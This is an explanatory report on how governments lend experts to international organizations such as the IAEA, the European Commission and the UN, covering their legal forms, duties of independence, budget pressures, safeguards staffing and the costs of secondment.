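# Seconded national experts and cost-free experts in international organizations

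## What a lent expert is and who pays

International organizations employ most of their professionals directly and pay them from dues that every member state owes. A lent expert is anyone who works inside an international organization (the host) while an outside government, institute or company (the lender) pays all or part of the cost. Examples include a nuclear engineer from a national laboratory and an official on loan from a ministry. Many of these postings are secondments, which are temporary moves with the right or the expectation of returning to the home employer.

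An international organization usually borrows an expert when it needs a rare skill for only a few years. A permanent post would outlast the need, and the organization may lack the money or authority to create one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that promotes civilian nuclear technology, borrows people for its safeguards, the inspections and measurements it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. SSTS's *Cost-Free Experts and Junior Professional Officers* (2017), the rules of the US government committee that approves the American loans, lists four reasons for lending them: to meet short-term needs that the agency's staff cannot meet, to supply expertise in specialized subjects, to raise the skills of the staff, and to help the agency cope with a tight budget. At the United Nations, the Secretariat may receive a new mandate before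 the General Assembly has decided what to spend on it, and lent experts can start the work in the meantime. The question of borrowing experts has now come up for a proposed international AI agency, which would set rules for advanced AI or verify that states and companies follow them, because many of the people able to test such systems work for a small number of companies and national institutes.

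### Three forms of loan

The names for these arrangements vary between organizations. The *Review of the use of non-staff personnel and related contractual modalities*, by the UN system's Joint Inspection Unit, found no common definition even of "non-staff personnel". The legal differences are clearer. A host can employ the expert itself with the lender's money, as the IAEA's guide for member states, *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), explains. It can direct the work of someone who stays on their home employer's payroll, as in the European Commission's *Commission Decision laying down rules on the secondment* (2008). Or it can place the expert in its secretariat without making them staff, as the United Nations' *Gratis personnel* (1999) provides.

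| | Cost-free expert (IAEA, type A) | Seconded national expert (European Commission) | Gratis personnel (United Nations, type II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The IAEA appoints the expert; the lending state signs a pledge letter | The Commission and the state's mission to the EU exchange letters; the home employment continues | The UN and the lender sign an agreement; the expert signs an undertaking |
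| Who pays | The lender gives the IAEA the full cost; the IAEA pays the salary | The home employer pays the salary and social security; the Commission usually adds an allowance | The lender pays salary, insurance and travel to the post; the UN pays for official trips and the office |
| Who gives instructions | The IAEA's Director General | Superiors in the Commission | The head of the UN office concerned |
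| Who can end the posting | IAEA staff rules apply; the lender can refuse an extension | The Commission or the employer, at three months' notice | The UN or the lender, at one month's notice |
| Where the expert works next | No rule in the guide | Normally back with the home employer | Anywhere except a UN Secretariat post, for six months |

The cost-free expert comes closest to an ordinary official, and the duties of the job determine the grade. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, points out that such experts are "cost-free" only to the IAEA. The agency does not issue a job offer until the lender's money has arrived. The lender therefore has little leverage over an expert already in post, at least until the contract runs out and an extension needs its consent. Experts funded this way are called type A. The IAEA also accepts type B experts, whom the lender pays directly,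 and type C experts, whose cost it shares with the lender. It takes only type A experts for work with confidential safeguards information, because its agreements with states oblige it to protect what it learns from them.

A seconded national expert stays on the home employer's payroll. Under the European Commission's decision, the expert must have worked for that employer for at least a year before the secondment and must remain in its service throughout. The Commission therefore pays no salary or pension, but it does pay an allowance, except to "cost-free" seconded experts. These experts also remain employees of their home administration, unlike the IAEA's type A experts. The employer can recall an expert without notice if its "essential interests" require it, whereas experts who want to leave early need the agreement of both the Commission and the employer. In *The Compound Machinery of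 Government*, a study of these officials, Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol observe that the whole system is based on the expectation that experts will return home.

The United Nations' term "gratis personnel" covers interns as well as lent experts. *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), by the General Assembly's advisory committee on budgets, gives a total of 6,166 gratis personnel for 2022 and 2023, of whom 81.3% were interns. The rest, a little over 1,150 people, fall into three groups. Associate experts, whom most organizations call junior professional officers (JPOs), are young professionals in their first international post, which a government pays for. Technical cooperation experts help carry out aid projects. Type II gratis personnel are mostly specialists whom a government or other body lends for a particular function. The 1999 instruction, which the United Nations lists as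 active in its personnel handbook, applies only to Type II personnel.

A type II expert takes orders from a UN official and observes UN rules, but under the model agreement is not UN staff in any respect. The expert's legal status is "expert on mission", a category in the convention on the UN's privileges and immunities. The lender pays the salary and takes on other obligations, such as reimbursing the UN if the expert damages its property through gross negligence. The six-month bar after the loan ends prevents it from leading straight into a permanent job. The instruction also requires a review, each time the Secretariat prepares a budget, of whether the function is still so specialized that the UN should not recruit its own staff for it.

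### The duty of independence

In all three forms, the expert must neither seek nor accept instructions from a government or any other outside authority. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter places the same ban on UN staff. It also commits member states to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence the staff. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, and the "paramount consideration" is efficiency, competence and integrity. Recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible is secondary and is given "due regard".

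Article VII of the IAEA Statute follows the Charter closely. Paragraph F, as printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), forbids the Director General and the staff to take instructions from any source outside the agency. Paragraph D, quoted in the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), also puts merit first and geography second, but unlike the Charter it asks for due regard to members' contributions. The agency therefore compares each region's share of posts with its share of the dues. On that measure, North America was 31 people short in June 2025 and the Far East was 52 short. The count covers only staff on the regular budget, which excludes cost-free experts, so a region can be counted as short of staff even while its governments pay for experts at the agency.

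Jean Monnet, the first president of the High Authority, the 1952 forerunner of the European Commission, wanted it to rely on a flexible staff of seconded top experts rather than a permanent corps of international officials, as Trondal and colleagues recount. But in the Commission, as in other international organizations, lent experts have remained an exception among officials whose careers depend on the organization.

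An expert whose salary, pension and next promotion depend on a ministry has reason to consider what the ministry would like, even if it never issues an instruction. Trondal and colleagues describe this as a double allegiance that exists from the outset. Cost-free experts are in a somewhat better position because the host pays their salary, but those who hope to return to a national laboratory may feel the same pressure. The ban on instructions cannot prevent this, but it gives experts a reason to refuse requests and the host grounds to dismiss those who comply.

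Lending experts also weakens selection on merit, though less obviously. The host still interviews candidates and can reject them, but the lender decides who reaches the interview. The SSTS generally considers only US citizens for posts that the United States sponsors. The host can then choose only the best of a few people from one country. That may be good enough where the country leads the field, but the competition is narrower than Article 101 implies. For comparison, the IAEA received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy it advertised between June 2023 and June 2025.

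Lending undermines the geographical principle most, because only some states can afford to lend experts. Sixteen of the IAEA's 180 members have arrangements to provide JPOs. At the UN, the imbalance extends to the permanent staff. According to the United Nations, 966 of the 2,612 associate experts who served between 2014 and 2023 moved into staff posts, and 87.9% of those 966 came from developed countries. A few governments, including Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, also sponsor young professionals from other countries, but most pay only for their own nationals.

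Hosts have mainly responded by extending the rules for staff to the people they borrow. The UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) applied Article 100 and the main parts of Article 101 to gratis personnel, and required the Secretariat to tell all member states when it needs them. Telling every state removes favouritism from the search, but it doesn't help a state that has no specialist to spare or cannot pay one to work abroad.

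### Why tight budgets lead to loans

An international organization typically has two kinds of income. All members must contribute to the regular budget on an agreed scale. Extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary, in money or in kind, and the giver often ties them to a purpose. A lent expert counts as an extrabudgetary contribution. In *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, Mayhew and Kirsten put the IAEA's proposed regular budget for 2024 and 2025 at €427.7 million a year, or 57% of its expected funds. Most of the remainder was voluntary.

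Since the 1980s member states have pressed the IAEA to keep its regular budget at zero real growth, which means that it rises only with inflation. Zero nominal growth is stricter, since the sum in euros stays the same and loses value to inflation every year. Sometimes the budget falls short of even zero real growth. For 2023 the agency calculated that it needed 11.6% more than the year before to keep up with inflation, but its members agreed to 6.6%, a difference of nearly €20 million on a 2022 budget of €390.2 million. Meanwhile, the agency's work has grown, with more member states asking for help and more nuclear sites to inspect.

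Salaries are hard to protect in these conditions. Mayhew and Kirsten report that the Director General has capped staff costs at 75% of the regular budget since 2022. In June 2025, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier, and the agency attributed the rise to budget constraints that had delayed recruitment. A cost-free expert needs no such post and adds nothing to the salaries in the regular budget, which makes the arrangement attractive to a manager with a frozen vacancy.

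Lenders have their own reasons to prefer this route. All members must negotiate any increase in the regular budget, and according to Mayhew and Kirsten, their main dispute is usually over how to balance promoting nuclear technology against safeguards, safety and security. A government that pays for an expert can choose the project and stop paying when the posting ends, whereas an increase in dues tends to be permanent and commits every other member too.

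In return for this convenience, the host loses some control over its own plans. Zhang and Inomata (2012), inspectors for the UN system, concluded in *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency* that more than a decade of zero or near-zero growth had made the agency increasingly dependent on voluntary money, which was unpredictable and often restricted. Their finding covers voluntary contributions as a whole, not lent experts specifically. There is more direct evidence from the lender's side that tight budgets encourage loans, since the SSTS openly lists budget relief among its reasons for them. Under the same American rules, the IAEA is still responsible for staffing its essential, routine and long-term work, but this division becomes harder to maintain as vacancies accumulate.

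The UN General Assembly took the opposite position in 1997, when it decided that the Secretariat should not seek gratis personnel for financial reasons. Budget cuts now make that principle harder to follow. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, and according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, it largely follows the Secretary-General's proposal to cut spending by 15% and staff posts by almost 19%.

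## Cost-free experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards borrows experts mainly through Member State Support Programmes (MSSPs), in which governments provide money, equipment, research and people at the department's request. The United States set up the first one in 1977. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) that the system arose because member states saw the IAEA as an organization that applies safeguards and wanted to keep research and development in their own hands. The agency therefore never built much research capacity, and it still turns to its members when it needs a new instrument or measuring technique.

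Twenty-three states and the European Commission now run support programmes. GAO found that voluntary cash contributions from member states paid the salaries of 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior professional officers (JPOs) in the safeguards department in 2022. Their work included analysis of the nuclear fuel cycle, staff training and data evaluation. A cost-free expert's post can last from one to seven years, while a JPO usually stays for two. Across the whole agency, member states paid for 57 JPOs between June 2023 and June 2025, according to the IAEA, compared with 58 in the previous two years.

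### From a stated need to a job offer

Before borrowing an expert, the department lists the capabilities it lacks. For the latest list, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the IAEA asked all its safeguards divisions what they needed. Section heads and directors then ranked the answers by how much each capability would strengthen safeguards findings, how much time or money it would save, whether the benefit justified the effort, what risk the department ran without it, and how urgent it was. The ranking produced seventeen top priorities for outside help, including ways to safeguard small modular reactors, methods for finding the age of uranium and plutonium in environmental samples, and artificial intelligence tools for analysing verification data.

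The IAEA marks each capability with the kinds of support it wants. "Expertise" means a cost-free expert, a JPO or a temporary consultant. A separate programme, which the department updates every two years, turns the needs into work plans. The department then draws up individual requests, called tasks, from these plans. A task can be for a person, a training course, equipment or the analysis of samples. The department can ask a particular country's support programme to take a task, and for the American programme it can also name a preferred laboratory.

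One such request to the United States, number 25/DS-001, is for an artificial intelligence engineer. The request is a task proposal that describes the duties of the post, and it goes to the SSTS, the committee in Washington that approves American loans of experts. The Department of Energy chairs the committee, and the Departments of State and Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each have one voting representative. The committee's general rules for the programme, *U.S. Support to IAEA Safeguards* (2017), require every task it accepts to be consistent with US government goals.

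The committee leaves recruitment to the International Safeguards Project Office (ISPO). ISPO has five staff members at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State and a liaison office attached to the US mission in Vienna, according to the laboratory's *About the International Safeguards Project Office*. Once the committee has approved a request, ISPO sends it to national laboratories and private companies, advertises the post and tries to find at least three candidates. It evaluates the applicants and submits the suitable ones to the IAEA, which interviews them and makes its choice.

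The State Department advances part of the programme's funds directly to the IAEA, which uses them to employ the expert. The programme keeps a reserve for the costs of an expert's departure. Soon after arriving in Vienna, the expert agrees a detailed work plan with a supervisor at the agency, who should send it to ISPO. The first assignment lasts two years. The SSTS can extend it by one or two years at a time, normally to a maximum of five years in total.

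The SSTS acknowledges that recruitment can be lengthy and attributes this to coordination between the two sides and to each side's internal procedures. The AI engineer's post has a 2025 request number, but Brookhaven National Laboratory's list of vacancies, which includes a newer post with a deadline of 20 November 2026, shows the IAEA still preparing an offer. A request for a senior specialist in measuring nuclear material has moved more slowly. The job description dates from May 2025 at the latest, yet the same list shows ISPO still making its first evaluation of the applicants. A department that needs someone within a few months would do better with a consultant.

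### Two posts and an old problem

*Artificial Intelligence Engineer* is the IAEA's job description for an engineer who would build tools for the people who analyse safeguards information. Much of the work concerns systems that search a collection of documents for relevant passages and give them to a language model, which bases its answer on them and cites them. The engineer would adapt openly available models and run them on the department's own computers, so that confidential information does not have to go to an outside company. The post is at grade P-3, in the middle of the professional scale, and requires at least five years' work with AI applications.

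The department is asking for a skill that few people acquire in a safeguards career, and a loaned expert can fill this kind of gap. But the delay matters more in AI than in most fields. The IAEA counts experience with models such as GPT-4 and BERT as an advantage, and both were several generations old by the time it was preparing its offer.

The measurement specialist would be more senior, at grade P-5, with at least ten years' experience. The field is non-destructive assay, which means measuring nuclear material without taking a sample or altering it, usually from the radiation it gives off. In the IAEA's *NDA Technology Expert* (2025), the agency asks for someone to lead work on three techniques:

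- imaging with fast neutrons, to re-establish what a cask of spent fuel contains after inspectors have lost track of it;
- calorimetry, which measures plutonium by the heat it produces;
- neutron generators, which probe fresh nuclear material so that detectors can measure its response.

The specialist would introduce techniques that the department does not yet use, write procedures for them and train the staff who will apply them in the field. This fits the American policy of lending people for new subjects and leaving routine work to the agency. The procedures and training should also allow other staff to use the equipment after the specialist leaves.

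Some needs continue after an expert's loan ends. Around the end of 2010, ISPO was recruiting a cost-free expert in business continuity and disaster recovery, which means keeping computer systems running, or restoring them, after a major failure. The department was still working on this more than a decade later. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the IAEA had finished a disaster recovery site for its Tokyo office by the end of 2024 and was laying the foundations for similar capabilities at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. The IAEA's 2026 list still has disaster recovery among the seventeen top priorities for outside support.

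This suggests that the department used a two-year loan for something it would always need, though it does not mean that the earlier expert failed. Computer systems and the threats to them have changed a good deal since 2010, and the same heading may cover different work. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Junior Professional Officers* also lists two junior posts with the same title, associate data evaluation officer. One was requested in 2025, and the IAEA was preparing an offer for it. The other was requested in 2026 and was open to applicants until 16 October of that year. Two requests in successive years look more like a steady demand for staff than a one-off project, although the tasks may differ.

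### How few lenders supply most of the help

In 2022 the IAEA was tracking 410 tasks across the 22 support programmes that then existed. The United States had the most, with 105 (26%), followed by the European Commission with 35, France with 29, the United Kingdom with 28 and Japan with 26. These five accounted for more than half of the total. Russia had 12 tasks and China only three. These counts are a rough guide to the size of each contribution, because a small study and a multi-year posting each count as one task.

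Funding is even more concentrated. The safeguards department received $27.4 million in voluntary cash contributions in 2022, and GAO put the US cash contribution to safeguards at $17.6 million. That is about 64%, although the two figures come from different records and may not match exactly. The US share of the voluntary funds that pay for lent experts is therefore more than twice its share of the regular budget, which is about a quarter.

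The experts' nationalities are harder to find, and the most useful source is more than thirty years old. A table in the IAEA's *Personnel Questions* (1993) lists 66 cost-free experts with contracts of six months or longer. They came from 19 countries and included 20 Americans and 12 Japanese. The document also gives the nationalities of the 600 professionals in posts subject to geographical distribution, the principle that the agency should recruit from as many parts of the world as possible.

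| | United States | Japan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-free experts, 1993 | 20 (30%) | 12 (18%) | 66 |
| Staff in posts subject to geographical distribution, 1993 | 102 (17%) | 18 (3%) | 600 |
| Support programme tasks, 2022 | 105 (26%) | 26 (6%) | 410 |
| Regular professional staff, 2025 | 98 (9%) | 21 (2%) | 1,136 |

In 1993, two countries supplied almost half of the cost-free experts but only a fifth of the staff in geographically distributed posts. Japan's share of the experts was six times its share of those posts. An expert's nationality is a fair, though not conclusive, guide to who paid, because lenders mostly put forward their own citizens.

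Cost-free experts changed the agency's overall mix of nationalities less than these percentages suggest, because regular staff outnumbered them nine to one. Including them with regular staff raises the combined American and Japanese share from 20% to just under 23%. They mattered much more in the specialized teams that relied on them.

The agency's public staffing reports no longer allow the same calculation. The nationality table for 2025 covers only staff on the regular budget, and the IAEA provides general information on cost-free experts and JPOs through an online portal for member states. Its companion report on women in the Secretariat also excludes both groups from its statistics. The job descriptions are inconsistent about whether such posts are subject to geographical distribution. The agency marked the AI engineer and the measurement specialist as not subject to it, but marked another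 American-funded post, in *Engineering and Foresight Officer* (2024), as subject to it.

This gap in the figures has become more important since 1993 because the American share of regular staff has roughly halved. The two counts use slightly different definitions, but that cannot explain such a large fall. If the United States and Japan still supply a large share of the cost-free experts, those experts make up for part of the shortage of regular staff from North America and the Far East.

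This concentration has a reasonable defence. Under the IAEA Statute, the Director General must consider members' contributions when recruiting, and the United States contributes the most. Nuclear expertise is also unevenly spread, and a state with no enrichment plant is unlikely to have a specialist in inspecting one. On this view, an expert on loan from a well-equipped state does not take a post from other states, because the post would not exist without the loan.

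But lending experts also benefits the states that send them. In *Member States Support Programmes*, the IAEA tells governments that placing experts in its Secretariat develops the governments' own competencies. Experts return from Vienna knowing how the agency works, what it finds difficult and whom to call there. States that cannot afford to lend experts miss this experience, even if they have qualified people.

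The IAEA offsets this a little by training people from states with less nuclear experience. Its safeguards traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals has taken 191 people from 75 states since 1983. The 2024 group had eight trainees, from countries including Namibia, Rwanda and Togo, and was supported by several richer member states and the European Commission. A newer scheme, TechTrack, could go further. The department is seeking voluntary contributions to fund up to 20 junior technical posts, and people of more than 100 nationalities have already applied. Under the usual American arrangement, by contrast, the United States looks for candidates among its own citizens. TechTrack's effect will depend largely on whether governments agree to pay for people from other countries.

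### What lent experts may do and whom they answer to

Under SSTS rules, American cost-free experts and JPOs at the IAEA may take part in inspections but cannot act as inspectors, manage staff or sign on the agency's behalf. The IAEA also pays its inspectors only from the regular budget. Agency officials told GAO that this is because voluntary contributions are not guaranteed, so core work cannot depend on them. The rule also prevents a government from paying the salary of someone who inspects its rival or its own reactors.

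It also limits the number of inspectors, which cannot grow faster than a budget that rises only with inflation. The agency can use voluntary contributions to buy inspectors better cameras or software, but not to hire more inspectors.

A lent expert can influence safeguards without conducting inspections. The AI engineer's search tools would help determine which documents an analyst sees first, and a flaw in them could hide a relevant report. A deliberate bias would be difficult to introduce because the engineer would work under a team leader and alongside other developers, and the job includes code reviews and testing. An unintended bias would be easier to miss, but that would be equally true if the engineer were paid from the regular budget.

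The measurement specialist's post raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. The job includes advising managers on which instruments to use and leading development tasks under the support programmes. For such tasks, the SSTS wants American resources used as fully as possible and any equipment bought with its funds to come from American firms where practicable. A US-funded expert could therefore advise the IAEA on whether to adopt equipment from an American laboratory, perhaps the one the expert came from and hopes to return to. The best instrument may well be American, given how much the United States spends on developing them, but it would still help if someone with no link to the supplier made the final decision.

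Methods of assessment are more sensitive. To decide how closely to watch a state, the IAEA estimates how long the state would need to obtain material for a bomb by each possible route, and it puts more effort into the faster routes. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly a secret plant could process enough material. If one government's experts had supplied those assumptions, other governments could have accused those experts of slanting inspections against particular countries.

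The IAEA avoided this by having specialists from 13 states, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission help define a standard model of an undeclared plant. It now uses the model to make assessments consistent. Agency staff do the assessments themselves, and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves the resulting approach to each state. Such a group takes longer to organize than a single posting, and its members still come only from states with expertise to offer. But they can check one another's work, whereas a lone expert's colleagues at home have no reason to check that expert's work.

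Lenders also want to know what they are paying for. The United States receives quarterly progress reports on its tasks. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, experts give these reports to their supervisors, who pass them to the IAEA office that administers the support programmes. The department then submits them to ISPO. This lets the agency remove anything confidential before a report reaches the lender. The agency cannot control what experts tell former colleagues in private, although as IAEA employees they are bound by the same duties as other staff.

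The agency allows only experts it employs itself to work with confidential information, and it processes sensitive material on a secure network with no outside connection. The AI engineer must be able to build tools for this kind of environment.

ISPO also tells applicants, without giving a reason, not to mention a security clearance anywhere in their documents. The instruction may be a precaution against revealing who has access to American secrets, but it also keeps the agency from learning a fact that other member states might find relevant. Many of the people best qualified to detect a weapons programme, whether regular staff or lent experts, have worked for a government that has one.

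Like cost-free experts, the IAEA's regular professionals work on fixed-term contracts, and the agency has a policy of rotating staff. In June 2025 it expected 360 of its 1,136 regular professionals to leave within seven years, 83 of them because they were already on their final contract. Staff who expect to leave may also be thinking about a job in a ministry or a national laboratory at home. The main difference is that one particular government chose to pay for the cost-free expert's post and can decline to extend it.

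### Lenders' choices, uncertain money and lost knowledge

Support programmes give the IAEA some things it could not easily buy with a larger budget. The agency has no enrichment plants or power reactors of its own, so it depends on member states to let its inspectors train in theirs. Germany's programme, for example, trains inspectors for work at enrichment plants. In the year to June 2025, the safeguards department held 34 of its 78 staff training sessions outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear facilities in member states. Experts who have worked with such equipment for years bring similar knowledge.

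The contribution of cost-free experts is difficult to separate from that of equipment and training. US officials told GAO that the IAEA does not track the value of in-kind help, and the number of tasks is a poor measure of their results. The IAEA now wants to report whether it has gained the capability it sought, not only whether a supporter has completed the request. This would also be a better test of a cost-free expert's work, because an expert can complete every item in the work plan and still leave the department unable to continue the work alone.

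The agency gives up some choice in return for this help. Formally, the IAEA decides what it needs and lenders respond. In practice, it directs requests to governments based on what its officials know of their interests, priorities and resources. This is sensible because a request that nobody will accept wastes time, but it may also lead officials to propose what a large lender is likely to fund and to leave out necessary but unattractive work. The ranking of priorities offers some protection, because managers judge each capability by its value to safeguards, not by lenders' willingness to pay. Comparing the published priorities with the tasks that lenders accept each year would show how well this protection works.

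Both sides also know that the money can stop. The IAEA advertises "No annual commitments" as a benefit of setting up a support programme. This flexibility attracts lenders but makes it difficult for the agency to plan, and its appeal for 2026 calls sustained and predictable support "imperative" for protecting what it has already built.

The United States, the largest lender, has so far been steady, supporting the department for almost fifty years. An expert already in Vienna has some protection because the money for the post arrives in advance. New requests for experts are more at risk, because no other government currently gives enough to quickly replace Washington's cash support for safeguards if it were cut. The IAEA is trying to reduce this risk by asking lenders to commit themselves to particular areas, such as training or laboratories, and by looking for new supporters, including private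 ones. It has some reason to hurry, because it expects that from the late 2020s the cost of replacing its existing safeguards equipment will exceed past levels of contributions. Posts for experts would then have to compete with cameras and laboratory instruments for the same voluntary funds.

The regular budget has also become less dependable. In late 2025 member states were about €135 million behind with their dues, enough to threaten operations and the payroll. A cost-free expert whose government has paid in advance may therefore have a safer salary than an official paid from the regular budget, although dues are usually assumed to be more reliable than voluntary contributions. The shortfall also strengthens the position of any government that pays its dues late but lends experts on time.

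Shortages of regular staff have recurred at the agency, though they look temporary in any single budget. In 1993 the IAEA had 101 vacancies among its 701 geographically distributed posts, or about one in seven, and said it was keeping some posts empty for financial reasons. The proportion was almost the same in 2025.

The department loses knowledge when staff change frequently. Safeguards projects can take more than a decade. In 2007, for example, the IAEA proposed a monitor that would check uranium cylinders at enrichment plants without an inspector present. Two American laboratories developed new methods of analysis with their own research money and other US government funds, and in 2013 the agency formally requested a prototype. One of the laboratories delivered it in February 2022, and the United States transferred a system to the agency under the US support programme in the year to June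 2025. An expert who stayed for the American maximum of five years would have been present for less than a third of that period.

Someone at the IAEA has to stay long enough to remember why engineers rejected an earlier design, or what a plant operator agreed to ten years ago. Regular staff are the obvious candidates, but many are leaving. Between June 2023 and June 2025, the agency made 175 appointments to regular professional posts, while 249 people left. Another 78 will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, including 30 in the safeguards department. Cost-free experts can pass on what they know only if a permanent colleague is there to learn from them.

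A host could plan for this by pairing each cost-free expert with a member of the regular staff from the start and making knowledge transfer part of the work plan. The measurement specialist's duties already include some of this transfer, through training and written procedures. The IAEA lists preserving knowledge during staff turnover among the capabilities for which it wants outside support, but not among its seventeen top priorities.

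## Seconded national experts at the European Commission: rules and cost

The European Commission proposes EU laws and checks that member states apply them. At any one time it has roughly a thousand seconded national experts (SNEs), far more than the IAEA's safeguards department borrows. Most come from ministries and other public bodies in the member states. They stay on their home employers' payroll.

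The terms for seconded national experts come from Decision C(2008) 6866, the European Commission's *Laying down rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008). Decision C(2010) 544 amended it in 2010 but did not change the rules on eligibility, length of posting or loyalty. The 2008 decision still applies in 2026. The Commission's *Adjustment allowances* (2025) relies on Article 17 of the decision for the rates paid from January 2026, as does *Adjustment of subsistence allowances for SNEs*, a notice from Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency.

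### Who can go, and how the Commission finds them

An SNE normally comes from an intergovernmental organization or a national, regional or local administration. Administrations here include parliaments, courts and central banks as well as ministries. The Commission set this limit to keep private interests from compromising its independence, but it allows exceptions. Its head of personnel can accept someone from a non-profit university or research organization, or from a public-sector body that was created by law, is funded mainly by public money and does less than half its work in competition with others. The commissioner responsible for personnel can also accept employers that do not meet these conditions, which allows secondment from companies in limited cases.

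Candidates need at least three years' experience in administrative, legal, scientific, technical, advisory or supervisory work. This experience must be at the level of the Commission's administrators, who handle policy; experience at the lower assistant level counts only for highly specialized jobs. Candidates must know one EU language thoroughly and a second well enough for the job. They must also be nationals of an EU state, one of the four European Free Trade Association (EFTA) states, or a candidate country that has a secondment agreement with the Commission, unless the head of personnel makes an exception.

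A Commission department can take an SNE only if the annual allocation of staff and money allows it. The personnel department then sends the vacancy notice to the permanent representations, the member states' missions to the EU in Brussels. In one such letter, the European Commission (2026) asks them to forward the notices to the relevant ministries. Applications come back the same way. Candidates have some time to get their employer's consent. For example, the European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of Seconded National Expert* (2026), dated 13 July 2026, had a deadline of 25 September.

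The decision requires an open and transparent selection, but in practice each government controls how widely its officials hear of a post. In April 2026 the ministers for European affairs of the German states, meeting as the EMK (2026), called on the federal government to resume advertising all vacancies at the EU institutions on public platforms.

The ministers also observed that most recent SNE notices were for highly specialized posts. For example, the European Commission (2026) wanted an expert at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to help with the methods behind statistics on international trade in services, including the switch to a new international manual. In another notice, *SNE recruitment*, the European Commission asks for a native speaker of Croatian, which in effect addresses the post to one country. Such recruitment is close to the scheme's purpose as stated in the decision,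 which is to bring in knowledge that the Commission cannot easily find among its own staff.

The initial secondment lasts between six months and two years. The Commission can extend it to a total of four years and, in exceptional cases, to six, which is one year more than the usual American limit at the IAEA. Experts who have served four years or more must wait six years before a second secondment. Those who left earlier can return without waiting, but normally only for the unused part of the four years.

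### The clauses against divided loyalty

The decision backs up the ban on outside instructions by limiting what an expert can do for either side:

- SNEs assist Commission staff and cannot do the work of a middle or senior manager, even as a stand-in for their immediate superior.
- They attend outside meetings in a delegation that a Commission official or temporary staff member leads. Alone, they can go only as observers or to gather information, unless the head of the department gives them a specific mandate with written instructions on the position to take.
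- They can never, on their own, negotiate for the Commission or commit it to anything, financial or otherwise. In court they can represent it only alongside an official.
- The Commission alone approves the results of their work and signs the documents that follow from it.

These limits protect the final decision better than the work that leads up to it. An SNE can write the first draft of a proposal, choose which options a manager sees and tell colleagues what national administrations will find workable. The expert's knowledge is most useful in this preparatory work, so the Commission could not prevent this influence without losing much of the benefit of the secondment.

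The check for conflicts of interest begins before the expert arrives. The department describes the intended duties to the expert and the employer, and both must confirm in writing that they know of no reason why the expert should not perform them. Both must report any later change, and the department keeps the correspondence. Experts must also withdraw from any matter in which they have a personal interest, avoid financial stakes in firms that deal with the Commission if those stakes could impair their independence, and declare a spouse's paid work.

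The procedure works well for detecting an expert who owns shares in a company under investigation, but less well for conflicts of interest involving governments. A finance ministry may lend a tax specialist to work on a directive that it will later negotiate in the Council, where national governments decide on EU laws. The decision does not specify whether that counts as a conflict, and the ministry is one of the parties that must declare it. Excluding all such cases would be impractical, since people who know a national tax system well tend to work for the government that runs it.

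SNEs cannot disclose information from their work without permission. They must tell their head of unit before publishing anything about EU business. To object, the head of unit must show within 30 working days that the text could seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests. Departments with sensitive work must obtain security clearance for an expert before recruiting them.

These rules would matter more under one recent plan. According to a question from a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, *Intelligence Online* reported in July 2026 that the Commission had opened about six posts for liaison officers with national intelligence services, and that national officials could fill them as SNEs. The officers would receive and analyse classified information from those services. An officer from one of the services would owe secrecy to both that service and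 the Commission, and each might want to know what the other had learned. Several states, including France, had reservations about an earlier plan for an intelligence unit at the Commission.

After the posting, former SNEs still owe the EU loyalty and must show integrity and discretion in the jobs they accept. But the decision sets no waiting period, so an expert can go straight back to the ministry and work on the same law on its behalf. A waiting period would defeat much of the purpose of secondment, because the ministry wants the expert's recent experience. The duty is hard to enforce because the main penalty in the decision is to end the posting, which has no effect on someone who has already left.

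The Commission can dismiss a seconded national expert without notice if the expert or the employer breaks the rules, or if the expert's status at home changes. The employer can also end the posting at three months' notice without giving a reason. Surveys of the experts would be needed to show whether these rules make them feel pressured.

### What a two-year loan costs

Ireland's central fund for secondments allows a rough estimate of what the home administration pays for an official who moves from Dublin to Brussels. In its 2021 strategy, *A Career for EU*, the Department of Foreign Affairs planned to raise the number of civil servants in the scheme from 24 to 50 a year. The scheme's budget rose from €2 million in 2021 to €4.2 million in 2026, according to the Government of Ireland's *Ireland on track to be appropriately represented in EU within 12 months* (2026). Dividing the 2021 budget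 by 24 and the 2026 budget by 50 gives about €83,000 and €84,000 per expert per year. This assumes that the scheme has reached its target and that the fund covers the full cost of employment.

The Commission pays a daily and a monthly allowance. The daily allowance is €180.65 in 2026, including weekends and holidays. The monthly allowance depends on distance and ranges from nothing, for experts from within 150 km, to €1,019.33, for those from more than 2,000 km away. Dublin is about 780 km from Brussels in a straight line, so the Irish official receives €335.47 a month.

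The example can be compared with the cost of a Commission temporary agent, a fixed-term employee in the same grades as officials. EU budget planners put the average cost of a temporary agent at €142,000 a year from January 2023, excluding about €29,000 for office space and computers, which an SNE also needs. SNE allowances follow EU staff pay, so their growth can be used to update this figure. The Brussels daily rate was €157.35 in the European Environment Agency's table *National expert allowances 2023* (2023) and has since risen by 14.8%. The same increase brings the cost of a temporary agent to about €163,000 a year.

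| | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Irish administration: employment costs | €84,000 | €168,000 |
| Commission: daily allowance | €66,000 | €132,000 |
| Commission: monthly allowance | €4,000 | €8,000 |
| **Total for the SNE** | **€154,000** | **€308,000** |
| Temporary agent, average cost | €163,000 | €326,000 |

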